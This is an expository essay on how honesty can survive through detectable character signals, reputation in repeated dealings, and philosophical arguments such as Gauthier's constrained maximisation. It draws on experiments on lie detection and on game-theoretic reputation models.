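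Suppose at first that reading the signals costs nothing. When honest people are very rare, only a score above 4 is convincing. A little over a tenth of honest people score that high, and they find each other and earn 4, while everybody else earns 2. Honest people therefore earn more on average than cheats and become more common. When cheats are very rare, almost any score is convincing, so most cheats find an honest partner and earn 6. Cheats then become more common, and the population settles at a mix of the two.

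鵜野 also adds a cost of reading the signals, equal to 0.5 in the joint venture. If people never misread the signals, that cost would leave 87.5 percent of the population honest. When the signals overlap, honest people do slightly better than cheats at 48 percent of the population and slightly worse at 62.5 percent, so the equilibrium lies between those shares. Most of the cheats in this population survive because they look like honest people, and fewer than a third survive because of the cost of reading the signals.

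### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Frank tested the premise in 1993 with two psychologists, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour and could make promises. Each then played a Prisoner's Dilemma once, in private, with each of the other two and predicted what they would do. Players cooperated 73.7 percent of the time overall, and 80.7 percent of the time when their partner expected them to. Players who were expected to defect did so 56.8 percent of the time, about twice the overall defection rate of 26.3 percent.

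The participants clearly had some ability to tell who would cooperate, but it was not worth much. By these figures they were right in about 76 percent of cases, and predicting cooperation every time would have been right in 74 percent. In the joint venture, raising the chance of an honest partner from 73.7 to 80.7 percent is worth 0.28, so a person would not pay 1 for it, although half an hour of someone's time may cost less than 1.

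Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed results. Joseph Manson and colleagues (2013) let students chat in threes without telling them that a Prisoner's Dilemma would follow, and found that the students could not tell who would defect. Charles Efferson and Sonja Vogt reported in the same year that people could not predict which men were trustworthy from their faces alone. Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay (2016) ran three new studies, reanalysed all the replications they knew of, and concluded that people do predict better than chance after meeting face to face, provided that everyone knows the game is coming. This fits better with the idea that useful clues come from talk about the game itself, such as a promise or the avoidance of one, than with the idea of a general look of honesty that a stranger could read at any time.

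Higher stakes do not seem to make prediction much easier. Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven (2012) showed people clips from a television show whose contestants played a Prisoner's Dilemma for prize money. On average, viewers put the chance of cooperation 7 percentage points higher for contestants who went on to cooperate than for those who did not.

Research on lie detection is much larger and gives less support to Frank. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, most of whom had watched or heard strangers without any other information. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing when half the statements are lies. They correctly identified 61 percent of true statements and 47 percent of lies. People with professional experience, such as police officers, did no better than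 students. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them. This is a problem for treating a blush as a sign of lying, because an honest person under suspicion may blush too.

Suppose a person judges partners this well in a population that is 75 percent honest, and accepts only those who seem truthful. The chance of an honest partner rises from 75 to 77.5 percent, which is worth 0.1 in the joint venture. If scrutiny costs more than 0.1, it is not worthwhile.

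These studies may understate how well people can recognise honesty. Most used short clips and lies of little consequence. They also tested whether people could spot a single lie, whereas Frank's argument is about judging character. An employer or a fiancé has months to form a view and can ask other people.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains the low scores by what he calls the truth default: people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious, which serves them well because most statements are true. Their accuracy therefore depends on how common lies are. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, judges would be right 59.6 percent of the time if nine statements in ten were true, whereas a listener who believed everything would be right 90 percent of the time. In Frank's terms, believing everyone is what honest people do when cheats are too rare to be worth looking for.

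Levine and his colleagues also asked students how they had discovered a lie in their own lives. Most had learned of it afterwards, from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and very few from the liar's manner alone. If that is typical, people do recognise cheats, but mainly by their record.

### Why mimics do not simply copy the signs

A mimic is someone who shows the signs of honesty without the disposition. Frank's model works only if mimics are rare or unconvincing. In a population that is 75 percent honest, a mimic who always passed scrutiny and accepted the first available partner would earn 6 with an honest partner and 2 with a dishonest one, or 5 on average. An honest person earns 3, so such mimicry must cost at least 2, or it will spread. If mimicry costs nothing, it must fail at least two times in three, even when every honest person scrutinises partners. The judges in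 Bond and DePaulo's review caught fewer than half of the lies.

Frank had several answers. As Collins summarises the book, people rely on emotions because they are hard to fake. If anyone could look sincere at will, people would stop paying attention to faces, and faking sincerity would bring no benefit. Mimics also do best when they are few, because many mimics would give honest people a reason to look more closely.

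鵜野 notes that the 1987 article compared mimics with butterflies. The monarch butterfly is poisonous, and its distinctive wing pattern teaches birds to leave it alone. The viceroy has a similar pattern and gains the same protection, but was thought to make no poison. The two have lived side by side for a long time, which would suggest that the copy is imperfect but that telling them apart is not worth a bird's effort. David Ritland and Lincoln Brower weakened the example in 1991, when they reported that birds find viceroys about as distasteful as monarchs, so the viceroy's warning is largely true. Some harmless species do imitate dangerous ones, however.

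Collins doubts that emotions are as hard to fake as Frank's argument requires, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. If cheats still fail to spread, that may be because people find them out and tell others, in which case reputation matters more than facial expression.

Samuele Centorrino and colleagues (2015) tested how hard one such sign is to fake. They filmed people introducing themselves before a game in which others could entrust them with money. Viewers sent more money to people whose smiles looked genuine, and those people did return more on average, as Frank would expect. But people playing for higher stakes also produced more convincing smiles. It seems that people can make themselves look somewhat more sincere by trying, and a cheat with enough at stake has a reason to try.

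The economist Larry Samuelson raised a deeper objection in a 2001 survey of how preferences evolve, and again a decade later in a survey with fellow economist Arthur Robson. Models like Frank's let preferences evolve but hold fixed the link between a preference and its outward sign, even though evolution acts on that link too. A mutant with the sign but not the preference would do better than either type in the model, so a theory that relies on visible preferences needs to explain why no such mutant appears.

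One reply is that the sign and the behaviour may have the same cause. Biologists use "green beard" for an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one. The arrangement fails once a mutation produces the beard without the helpfulness. Guilt is different if the same feeling causes blushing and deters dishonesty, because a person who loses the feeling also loses the blush. This makes it harder for a single mutation to produce a mimic, though people could still learn to produce the sign in some other way, as actors do.

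The result may be an arms race between the ability to read people and the ability to fool them. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* points out that such a race could, but need not, end in a standoff where both abilities improve and neither gains on the other. In Frank's account, people invest more in scrutiny when cheats do more damage. By the same logic, cheats should invest more in manipulation when they gain more from cheating.

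In the joint venture, when 75 percent of people are honest, a cheat would gain more from a perfect disguise than an honest person would from free and perfect scrutiny. The disguise would raise the cheat's earnings from 3 to 5, while scrutiny would raise the honest person's from 3 to 4. Most people the cheat meets are honest, so a disguise is useful more often than the ability to see through one. This doesn't settle who wins, since a disguise may also be harder to perfect. A later model lets the ability to deceive evolve along with its cost.

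Even if mimics won and signs carried no information, honesty could still survive where honest people happen to meet each other. Alger and Weibull (2012) asked which preferences last when nobody can see anyone else's. Their answer is a mixture of selfishness and a wish to do what would be right if everyone did the same. The weight on the moral part equals the "index of assortativity", which measures how much more likely people of one type are to meet that type than people of the other type are.

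The same index determines whether honest people earn more than cheats in the joint venture. Suppose that honest people have an honest partner 80 percent of the time and cheats have one 20 percent of the time, a difference of 60 points. Honest people then earn 3.2 and cheats 2.8. If the figures are 70 and 30 percent, honest people earn 2.8 and cheats 3.2. Honest people earn more when the difference is greater than 50 points. Families and close neighbourhoods might produce a difference that large. Strangers who must rely on reading faces would need to be far better at it than the experiments suggest they are.

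### Commitment as an explanation of morality

Aslıhan Akdeniz and Matthijs van Veelen have recently defended Frank's idea as an explanation of human morality in general. Most theories of how cooperation evolved explain it by repeated dealings or by relatives and neighbours helping each other. Other apes also have repeated dealings and relatives, yet humans cooperate more. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that humans face different games, in which one person must act first and rely on what another will do later.

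In one of their examples, a person can keep 3 euros or give them to a partner, which doubles them to 6. A selfish partner would keep all 6, so a sensible person gives nothing. If the partner is visibly committed to returning 4, the first person ends up with 4 instead of 3 and the partner with 2 instead of nothing. The partner loses money at the moment of returning it, but as a blog post from Cambridge University Press on this argument explains, the first person would not have invested otherwise.

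Friendship has a similar structure. Suppose two friends each have an even chance of getting 3 or nothing, and that when only one gets 3, sharing leaves both with 2. Friends who always share average 1.75 each, and those who never share average 1.5. But whenever only one friend gets 3, that friend has a reason to back out, which could explain why people care so much whether affection is sincere.

Commitment can also be harmful. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Someone known to reject small shares will be offered larger ones. Similarly, a mafia boss will collect more if he is known to burn down the shops of people who don't pay. Akdeniz and van Veelen count this in favour of their theory, because people are vengeful as well as kind. They also note that people reject unfair offers less often when a computer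 has generated them. We would expect this if the purpose of rejection is to influence whoever makes the offer.

They concede that pretenders can invade a population of committed people. They add that a population without commitment can be invaded too, so they expect an endless contest between the committed, the pretenders and the people trying to tell them apart. They prefer to set aside how commitment became credible and start from the evidence that people behave as if they had it. People return money to strangers in anonymous experiments, and many turn down unfair offers at their own expense.

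But this evidence shows only the costs of being committed. For commitment to have evolved as Frank proposed, other people must be able to see it at least some of the time. Some support for this comes from a 2018 experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and colleagues, in which people who saw only photographs guessed better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer. In Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher's 2003 experiment, proposers had better information because they could see what each responder had accepted and rejected before. Responders held out for more than they did when nobody could see their record. Some had refused low offers even in private, but others were evidently refusing them to build a reputation.

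## What a reputation for honesty is worth

People usually discover a lie after the liar has gained from it. Discovery can still deter lying if the liar will later need the trust of the same people, or of others who have heard about the lie. In Frank's account, honest people have a conscience that stops them from cheating even in a single deal. Reputation, meaning what others believe about a person because of past conduct, can keep even purely selfish people honest, but only while they still have enough future trust to lose.

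### When future trust outweighs a lie

In a simple model, a speaker deals with listeners once per period, with no fixed end. Their trust is worth v to the speaker in each period. A lie brings an immediate extra gain of G, but listeners find out with probability m, and then nobody trusts the speaker again. The speaker values a payoff n periods away at δⁿ times the same payoff today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

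Future trust is then worth vδ + vδ² + vδ³ + …, which adds up to vδ/(1 − δ). A lie destroys it with probability m, so a selfish speaker tells the truth if

G ≤ m·v·δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose that a lie gains 5 and trust is worth 1 per period. If δ is 0.9, future trust is worth 9, so the speaker is honest only if m, the chance that a lie is noticed, is at least 5/9, or 0.56. If δ is 0.98, future trust is worth 49, and an m of about 0.10 is enough. If we instead read δ as the chance that there will be another dealing, a speaker with a δ of 0.9 expects nine more dealings and a speaker with a δ of 0.98 expects 49. A shopkeeper with regular customers may therefore stay honest even if almost nine lies in ten would go unnoticed, while a trader passing through would not.

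Listeners can deter lying by withholding their trust for a limited time. If they withhold it for T periods, a liar who is caught loses vδ(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ), where v is the value of being trusted for one period and δ is the discount factor. When δ is 0.98, six periods are enough to deter lying if every lie is discovered, and 36 are enough if one in five is.

Reputation can't keep a speaker honest when the speaker has no future trust to lose. If both sides know which dealing will be the last, the speaker will lie in it and the listener won't believe them. The speaker then has no trust to protect in the dealing before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier one. Someone already known as a liar also has nothing to lose, so two people with the same character may behave differently because one of them told a lie years ago. And if listeners never believe anybody, v is zero and everybody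 may as well lie, so the babbling equilibrium remains possible even when dealings are repeated.

In repeated dealings, unlike in the one-shot inspection game, everybody can be honest as long as lies come to light without costly checks. For example, the buyer of a bad car finds out by driving it. If only costly checks reveal lies, universal honesty fails for the same reason as in the one-shot game, because checking would stop if everybody were honest, and m would fall to zero.

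### Why strategic people imitate honest ones

Listeners seldom know whether a speaker is a committed type or a strategic type. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that even a small chance that someone is a committed type can change how strategic types behave.

Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a speaker is committed to honesty, learns after each statement whether it was true, and believes only statements that are more likely true than false. When the listener disbelieves a statement, they think it is at least 50 percent likely to be a lie. If it turns out to be true, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the speaker is committed to honesty. Six disbelieved truths raise that probability from 1 percent to at least 64 percent, which is enough to make the speaker's next statement more likely true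 than false, so the listener believes it. A strategic speaker can therefore earn trust by telling at most six truths that the listener doesn't believe. With δ at 0.98, the speaker gives up less than 6 out of a total value of 50 by doing this.

*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) applies this reasoning to promises. In its main example, a firm announces the quality it will supply, and customers see whether it has kept past promises. They buy only if they expect high quality. In half the periods, high quality is cheap to produce and the firm earns 1 by selling it. In the other half, it is expensive and the firm loses 1 by selling it. A reputation for always supplying high quality is therefore worth nothing on average. A reputation for keeping promises is worth ½ per period on average, because the firm can promise high quality when it is cheap, and admit to low quality and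 sell nothing when it is expensive.

The honest type in this model chooses its promises freely but keeps them whenever it can. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, in any equilibrium, a patient strategic firm can earn about as much as if it could bind itself to its promises. Their proof requires that every possible set of options sometimes arises, including sets with only one option. Otherwise, the honest type might never make certain promises, and customers could take such a promise as a sign that the firm is strategic. In the example, if the firm can always choose either quality, its reputation earns it nothing in some equilibria.

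The firm must also nearly always know whether it will be able to keep its promises. Fudenberg and colleagues mention Lincoln Electric, which promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses abroad then wiped out those profits. If honest firms often break promises by accident, a broken promise is weaker evidence of dishonesty.

More information about the past can make reputation less valuable. If customers see every past promise and action, a strategic firm has to make the same promises as an honest firm, as well as keep them. The honest firm may have different preferences, so those promises may not suit the strategic firm. In one example, the strategic firm earns 1.75 per period in such an equilibrium, although it could earn almost 2 by binding itself.

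### Partial honesty and cashing in

An imitator need not be honest all the time. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) considers a health agency that learns in each period whether the risk of infection is high. Suppose the risk is high a quarter of the time. People want to take precautions only when the risk is high, but the agency always wants them to. Everyone learns the true risk afterwards.

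If the agency could commit to a policy, it would do best to warn whenever the risk was high and also a third of the time when it was low. Half of its warnings would be false, and the public would be only just willing to follow them. People would take precautions half the time, compared with a quarter of the time under an honest agency.

The agency in the model cannot bind itself, but the public thinks it may be a mostly honest type, which issues false warnings at a fixed, lower rate, say in 20 percent of low-risk periods. The public would follow this type's warnings, since 62.5 percent of them are true. A strategic agency imitates this type but lies somewhat more often. Suppose the public thinks the two types are equally likely, and the strategic one lies in 40 percent of low-risk periods. A false warning then lowers the probability the public gives to the mostly honest type from 50 to 33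 percent, and an admission that the risk is low raises it to 57 percent. If the mostly honest type never lied, one false warning would destroy the agency's reputation.

Mathevet and colleagues find that the agency's behaviour depends on how good its reputation is:

- With a poor reputation, it lies so often that the public is indifferent between following a warning and ignoring it.
- With a better one, the public strictly prefers to follow warnings. The agency still sometimes admits that the risk is low, because a false warning would gain precautions now at the expense of later trust.
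- With an extremely good one, it cashes in and issues a warning every time. The public still follows, and another honest admission would add too little trust to be worthwhile.

A patient agency starts exploiting its reputation late. With δ at 0.98, it starts only when its expected payoff reaches 98 percent of what it would get if people always took precautions. Because the strategic agency lies more often than the type it imitates, its reputation tends to fall and disappears in the long run.

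As the agency becomes more patient, its rate of lying in low-risk periods approaches one third at almost every level of reputation, however rarely the mostly honest type lies. About a quarter of all its announcements are then false. The public's willingness to follow warnings determines this rate of lying, much as the listener's willingness to check determines the share of liars in the inspection game. The result applies to the agency's best equilibrium and assumes that the agency lies more when its reputation is better, a pattern that Mathevet and colleagues found in nearly all of their computations for patient agencies but did not prove.

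The agency gains little from imitating a type that lies almost a third of the time. To stay credible at ordinary levels of reputation, it can lie only slightly more often than that type. False warnings then hardly affect its reputation, so the threat of losing trust does little to restrain it.

Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, reaches a similar outcome without any committed types. Every sender would gain 1 from persuading the receiver and bears a psychological cost of lying below 1, but receivers do not know how large that cost is. If p is the chance that the sender has good news and c̄ is the highest cost that receivers think possible, a very patient sender with cost c can earn at most about

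p·[1 + (c̄ − c)/(2p + c̄(1 − 2p))].

A sender with no scruples benefits from the chance that other senders have them. Let p be a quarter again. A sender known to have no scruples can earn 0.25. If receivers think the sender's cost of lying might be as high as 0.5, the same sender can earn up to 0.42. As the highest possible cost approaches 1, that maximum approaches 0.5, which is what the health agency could earn by binding itself to its best policy.

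In the equilibria that Pei constructs, even the most scrupulous type lies sometimes, so a lie does not prove that the sender is a less scrupulous type. Less scrupulous senders can therefore lie, lose some of their reputation, and rebuild it by telling the truth. Adding a type so scrupulous that it would never gain from lying can undo this. Moderately scrupulous people may then do better by imitating the most scrupulous ones and lying less. When they do, a lie becomes stronger evidence that the sender is unscrupulous, and the unscrupulous earn less.

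### Records that leave out lies

These agencies and senders cannot hide their lies for long, because everybody eventually learns the truth. Online sellers often can. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller of refurbished phones whose public score rises after each honest admission of a defect and falls only after a lie that a buyer detects. If the seller lies about a fraction u of the defective phones and buyers detect a fraction γ of those lies, the score settles around

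(1 − u)/(1 − u + γu).

If a seller lies about half of the defective phones and buyers detect one lie in five, the seller's score is 0.83, although the true rate of honesty is 0.5.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin show that a seller gains from managing the score only because buyers fail to correct for undetected lies. If buyers know how many lies go undetected and correct for them, the seller does best either to be always honest or always to lie. When the score moves slowly, alternately building trust and exploiting it earns the seller no more than holding the score at one well-chosen level. Alternating does earn more when demand is seasonal, because the seller can save the lies for the busy months.

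Sellers can sometimes erase a bad record. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023), honest types never erase anything, while opportunists can erase records of their bad actions at a low cost. A long clean record is still valuable, and opportunists still have a reason to build one. But over a long enough career, an opportunist's average payoff is little more than the minimum payoff that others could hold them to.

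### A reputation for vigilance

Listeners can have reputations too. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a sender who repeatedly chooses whether to deceive and a receiver who chooses whether to trust or check. Everybody sees whether the receiver checks, but only a check reveals what the sender did. The sender may be committed to honesty, and the receiver may be committed to checking every time. If a check exposes a deception, the relationship ends.

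The receiver checks when the sender's reputation for honesty is low, and the sender deceives only when the receiver's reputation for vigilance is low. The sender's reputation improves if a check finds that the sender told the truth. It stays the same if the receiver trusts without checking, because nobody learns what the sender did. A receiver who trusts once permanently loses the reputation for vigilance, since a committed checker would have checked. This result depends on assuming that committed checkers never skip a check. A tax office known for auditing one return in ten would not lose that reputation by accepting one return without an audit.

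Checking tapers off because each clean check makes the next one less likely to expose a lie. Suppose the sender has an even chance of being committed, and a strategic sender deceives 40 percent of the time. The first check then has a 20 percent chance of exposing a lie. If the message turns out to be true, the chance the sender is committed rises to 62.5 percent, and the next check has a 15 percent chance of exposing a lie. After four clean checks, that chance falls to 4.6 percent, below the 5 percent needed to make a check worthwhile in the inspection game with the original numbers. A strategic sender who tells the truth through the early checks can therefore expect fewer later on.

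In a simplified version of the model, Lukyanov finds that the sender is indifferent between telling the truth and deceiving when the receiver checks with probability (1 − δ)/δ. This is the condition for honesty in repeated dealings when G equals v and a lie becomes known only through a check. The probability is 11 percent for δ = 0.9 and 2 percent for δ = 0.98, so a long relationship needs very little checking.

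The more tempting deception is, the better the sender's reputation must be before the receiver stops checking. When checks cost more, the receiver stops sooner. (One passage in Lukyanov gives the opposite effect for cost, but the formula next to it supports the effect given here.) The model predicts that broken relationships will cluster after bursts of checking, and that a period of probation can deter deception as effectively as ending the relationship. Lukyanov suggests testing these predictions on data from auditing, insurance and online platforms.

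### Keeping honesty without catching a lie

Reputation can sustain honesty even if nobody ever finds out whether a particular statement was true. *Honesty through repeated interactions* (Rich and Zollman, 2015) shows this with the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a chick can beg for food and a parent decides whether to feed it. The parent wants to feed the chick only when it is needy, but the chick wants food either way. In the usual analysis, fully honest begging cannot last if begging does the chick little harm.

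In Rich and Zollman's model, the parent keeps track of how often the chick begs. The parent never learns whether the chick was needy, but knows how often chicks are needy and stops feeding one that begs more often than that. Suppose that a chick is needy on 30 days in 100, and that food is worth 8 to it on those days and 3 on others. It can beg 30 times before the parent stops responding, so it does best to beg on the days when it is needy. Moving one request to a day when it isn't needy would lose it 5. Begging is then completely honest, even if begging does the chick no harm. A referee who may call only one student in ten outstanding has a similar reason to save the word for the best students.

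A more tolerant parent gets less honesty. If it accepts begging on 40 percent of days, the chick uses the extra days to beg when it is not needy, and a quarter of its begging is false. This can also be an equilibrium, as long as false begging is not so common that the parent would do better to ignore all begging.

Real parents would need some tolerance, because need varies by chance. Over 20 days, a chick that is needy 30 percent of the time has a 39 percent chance of being needy on more than six days. A parent who allowed only six requests would often punish an honest chick. Allowing nine would reduce that risk to about 5 percent, but about a third of a dishonest chick's requests could then be false.

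The evidence from animals is mixed. Biologists have found little sign that begging is costly for young birds, which is a problem for theories that rely on costly signals but not for this one. In several experiments, rodents and primates responded less to individuals whose alarm calls had proved unreliable, although meerkats did not. Reed warblers, however, feed cuckoo chicks that beg faster than their own young would. Rich and Zollman note that most experiments test only normal levels of begging, so they cannot show whether parents would stop feeding a chick that begged far too much.

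### Lies that nobody can prove

Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, tested how reputation affects the kinds of lies people tell. Half the participants were project managers and half investors. In each round, a manager privately saw three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and announced a number of stars. The investor decided whether to invest 100 tokens, and the computer then drew one of the three cards and showed it to both. An investor who had invested received 300 tokens if the card had a star and 30 if it was blank. The manager received 30 tokens, plus 200 if the investor invested.

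If a manager announces three stars and the card drawn is blank, the card proves that the manager lied. An announcement of two stars is consistent with either a star or a blank card, so a manager who has one star or none can claim two without that draw exposing the lie. Tergiman and Villeval call such lies deniable.

In one treatment, 84 people changed partners at random after every round, while in the other, 78 people kept the same partner throughout, so managers could build a reputation. Everyone played 27 rounds but knew only that there would be between 20 and 40, so they couldn't plan for the last one. The table shows how often managers told each kind of lie when they had the chance, leaving out the few managers who never lied.

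| Lie | Chance that the draw exposes it | Changing partners | Same partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars announced, none held | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Three announced, one held | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Three announced, two held | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Deniable lie | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Reputation almost eliminated the riskiest lies and reduced the share of announcements that were false from 50.4 to 30.5 percent. But it had no clear effect on deniable lies, and managers with a fixed partner told more of them as the game went on. Of these managers, 47.4 percent announced three stars whenever they had them and otherwise told only deniable lies, compared with 8.6 percent of those who changed partners. With a fixed partner, managers who followed this strategy earned about 30 tokens more on average than those who did not.

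The managers had good reason to avoid exposure. Investors with a fixed partner invested only 16 percent of the time in the round after they caught a lie, compared with 63 percent after a blank card that did not expose a lie. At 200 tokens per investment, exposure cost a manager about 94 tokens in the next round alone. In the condition for honesty, m is close to zero for a deniable lie, so even a very valuable reputation does little to prevent it.

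Deniable lies did limited harm in this experiment, because investing was worthwhile on average unless the manager had no stars. Tergiman and Villeval also deliberately made lying unusually tempting by setting a high payment for attracting an investment.

Investors could have discovered more by counting announcements, as the parent does in Rich and Zollman's model. An honest manager would announce two or three stars half the time, but managers with a fixed partner did so 72 percent of the time, or in about 19 of 27 rounds. The chance that an honest manager would do so at least 19 times is about 3 percent. Investors could see all of their partner's past announcements on the screen, but their decisions did not clearly respond to how far those announcements departed from what chance would produce.

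## Whether to be honest when a lie would not be discovered

The argument from reputation does not support honesty when the chance of discovery is low enough. When a lie gains 5 and future trust is worth 49, lying is the better choice under the condition for honesty in repeated dealings if the chance of discovery is below about 10 percent. If nobody could ever find out, lying is better under the same condition for any gain.

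Thomas Hobbes discussed the problem in *Leviathan* (1651), where a character he calls the Foole sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it benefits him. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) describes how the philosopher David Gauthier took up Hobbes's answer and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. This section considers four replies to the Foole, starting with Gauthier's.

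### 1. Choose a disposition, not an act

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what benefits him most. A constrained maximiser keeps to a fair joint plan even when cheating would benefit her more, but only if she expects her partner to do the same.

Gauthier assumed that people can see each other's dispositions, but imperfectly. Set the payoff from cheating an honest partner at 1 and the honest partner's payoff at 0. Two people who cooperate get u″ each, and two who don't get u′ each, where u″ is larger than u′ and both lie between 0 and 1. Three more quantities matter:

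- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one who recognises her, and so falls victim to him.

Everyone can count on u′ by refusing to cooperate. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ on top of that when she and another like her recognise each other, and loses u′ when a cheat takes her in. She therefore expects

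u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ whenever he takes in a constrained one, so he expects u′ + rq(1 − u′). The constrained maximiser does better if

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

The first term compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects what honest people lose to cheats, and it grows as cheats become more common.

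With u′ = 1/3, u″ = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the two terms are 2 and 1, so p must be more than three times q. These values of u′ and u″ are the payoffs of the original joint venture divided by six. For that venture the condition reduces to p/q > 1 + 1/r. The ratio p/q must exceed 11 when a tenth of the population is constrained and about 2.1 when nine tenths are, and it must always exceed 2.

Constrained maximisation therefore pays better the more common it is. If p is three times q, constrained maximisers earn more than the others when they make up over half the population, and less when they make up under half. In Frank's scrutiny model, by contrast, cheats do well when honest people are common, because honest people stop looking. Sugden points out in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that Gauthier did not show that constrained maximisation is always the better disposition.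 Gauthier accepted that it would not pay in a world of Fooles, and he used informal speculation to support his view of how visible dispositions are.

The experiments on judging honesty allow a rough test. Suppose two people cooperate only if each independently judges the other honest, and cheats recognise honest people as well as anyone does. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges believed 61 percent of true statements and 53 percent of lies, which makes p/q about 1.15. The figures from the experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan imply that players expected cooperation from 89 percent of those who went on to cooperate and 60 percent of those who didn't, which makes p/q about 1.5. Both ratios are below 2, so constrained maximisation would not pay in the joint venture at any value of r. It could pay where cheating gains less. If u′ is 0.1 and u″ is 0.9, a ratio of 1.25 is enough in an evenly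 divided population.

*Translucent Players* (2016) applies the same idea to a single intention. Suppose a partner intends to be honest with probability β, but notices a plan to cheat with probability α and then cheats too. If a player who cooperates gives up c and the other person gains b, cooperating is rational when αβb > c. In the joint venture b is 4 and c is 2, so αβ must exceed one half. If 90 percent of partners intend to be honest, cooperating is rational only when a plan to cheat has at least a 56 percent chance of being noticed in time. If such plans are never noticed, cheating is always better.

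Even where the condition holds, it may be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who pays a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness, and the money arrives before the time for drinking it. The intention is worth having, but once the money has arrived, drinking the toxin brings only the illness. Similarly, once somebody's partner has done a fair share of the work, the honest disposition has already brought its benefit, and acting on it lowers that person's payoff by 2.

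Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational, so are the choices that express it. MacIntosh writes in *Two Gauthiers?* that Gauthier took himself to have justified *voluntary* compliance with morality from instrumental rationality alone, meaning the efficient pursuit of whatever one wants. The difficulty is that the compliance must be voluntary. If the disposition is a mechanism that a person cannot override, it produces honest acts without giving a reason for them. If it changes what the person wants, honesty is no longer a sacrifice, and the person is maximising after all. The second possibility seems closer to how honest people live, but it makes Gauthier's constrained maximiser hard to distinguish from Frank's person with a conscience. By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing rational cooperation as constrained maximisation.

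Franssen (1994) objected in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that the argument works only for a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The derivation holds everyone else's disposition fixed. If the others are choosing dispositions too, r depends on their choices, so nobody can treat it as given.

The argument also does not protect people who are easy to fool. A gifted liar faces a higher q than others, and a higher q gives him less reason to reform.

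### 2. Decide as if the choice revealed your character

In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2016) proposed making individual decisions by comparing the consequences of each option while pretending that choosing it makes everybody know he is the kind of person who would choose it. Before breaking a promise, he counts what he would have lost if the other person had known all along that he would break it. Before passing on a secret, he counts the chance that his friend, knowing he would do so, would never have told him. In the condition for honesty, this amounts to setting the chance of discovery to 1 and adding the value of the trust he has already received.

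Some lies pass this test. Christiano says he would probably lie if declining to answer a question would give away what he wanted to hide. He would not mind people knowing that about him.

He doesn't think a choice can alter what people believed beforehand. But their beliefs must have come from past dealings with him or with similar people, from his reputation, from reading his manner, or from working out what he would do. He argues that each of these sources tends to reflect how he really decides. If they account for all their beliefs about him, pretending that his choice reveals his character should lead to roughly the same decisions as considering each source separately.

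Part of Christiano's argument depends on his decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only what an act will cause, so it includes a lie's effect on future trust but not the trust a listener gave yesterday after studying the speaker's face. Christiano uses updateless decision theory, which recommends the policy that would have looked best before one learned the details of one's situation. He also considers that people who think as he does will probably choose as he does. Anyone who rejects these steps can count only the lie's future effects and still faces the gap between disposition and act that troubled Gauthier.

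Another part of the argument needs no unusual decision theory. Suppose Alice has either a 50 percent or a 5 percent chance of noticing that Bob has behaved badly. Christiano expects her reaction, if she notices, to be about ten times as strong when the chance is 5 percent. Bob's expected loss would then be about the same in both cases, since 0.05 × 10 equals 0.5 × 1. Christiano gives three reasons for expecting the stronger reaction.

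The first is deterrence. If a lie gains Bob 5 and Alice notices half of such lies, losing 10 when caught cancels the gain. If she notices one in twenty, he must lose 100. Christiano allows that Alice may hold back if a harsher reaction hurts her disproportionately more. But even if she is willing to react harshly, she can only withdraw the trust she would otherwise have given. If that trust is worth 49 to Bob, losing all of it one time in twenty is an average loss of 2.45, so he still gains by lying.

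His second reason is that Alice has less evidence about behaviour that she rarely sees. Suppose she learns what Bob did on 50 out of 100 occasions of one kind, and on 5 out of 100 of another. One lie that she discovers moves her average by 2 percentage points for the first kind and 20 for the second. This argument works if she keeps a separate average for each kind, but Bayes' rule gives a different answer if she is asking whether Bob is a dishonest person. If dishonest people tell a certain lie ten times as often as honest people, catching Bob in it multiplies the odds that he is dishonest by ten. The chance of catching him doesn't change this result, because it is the same for both types and cancels out.

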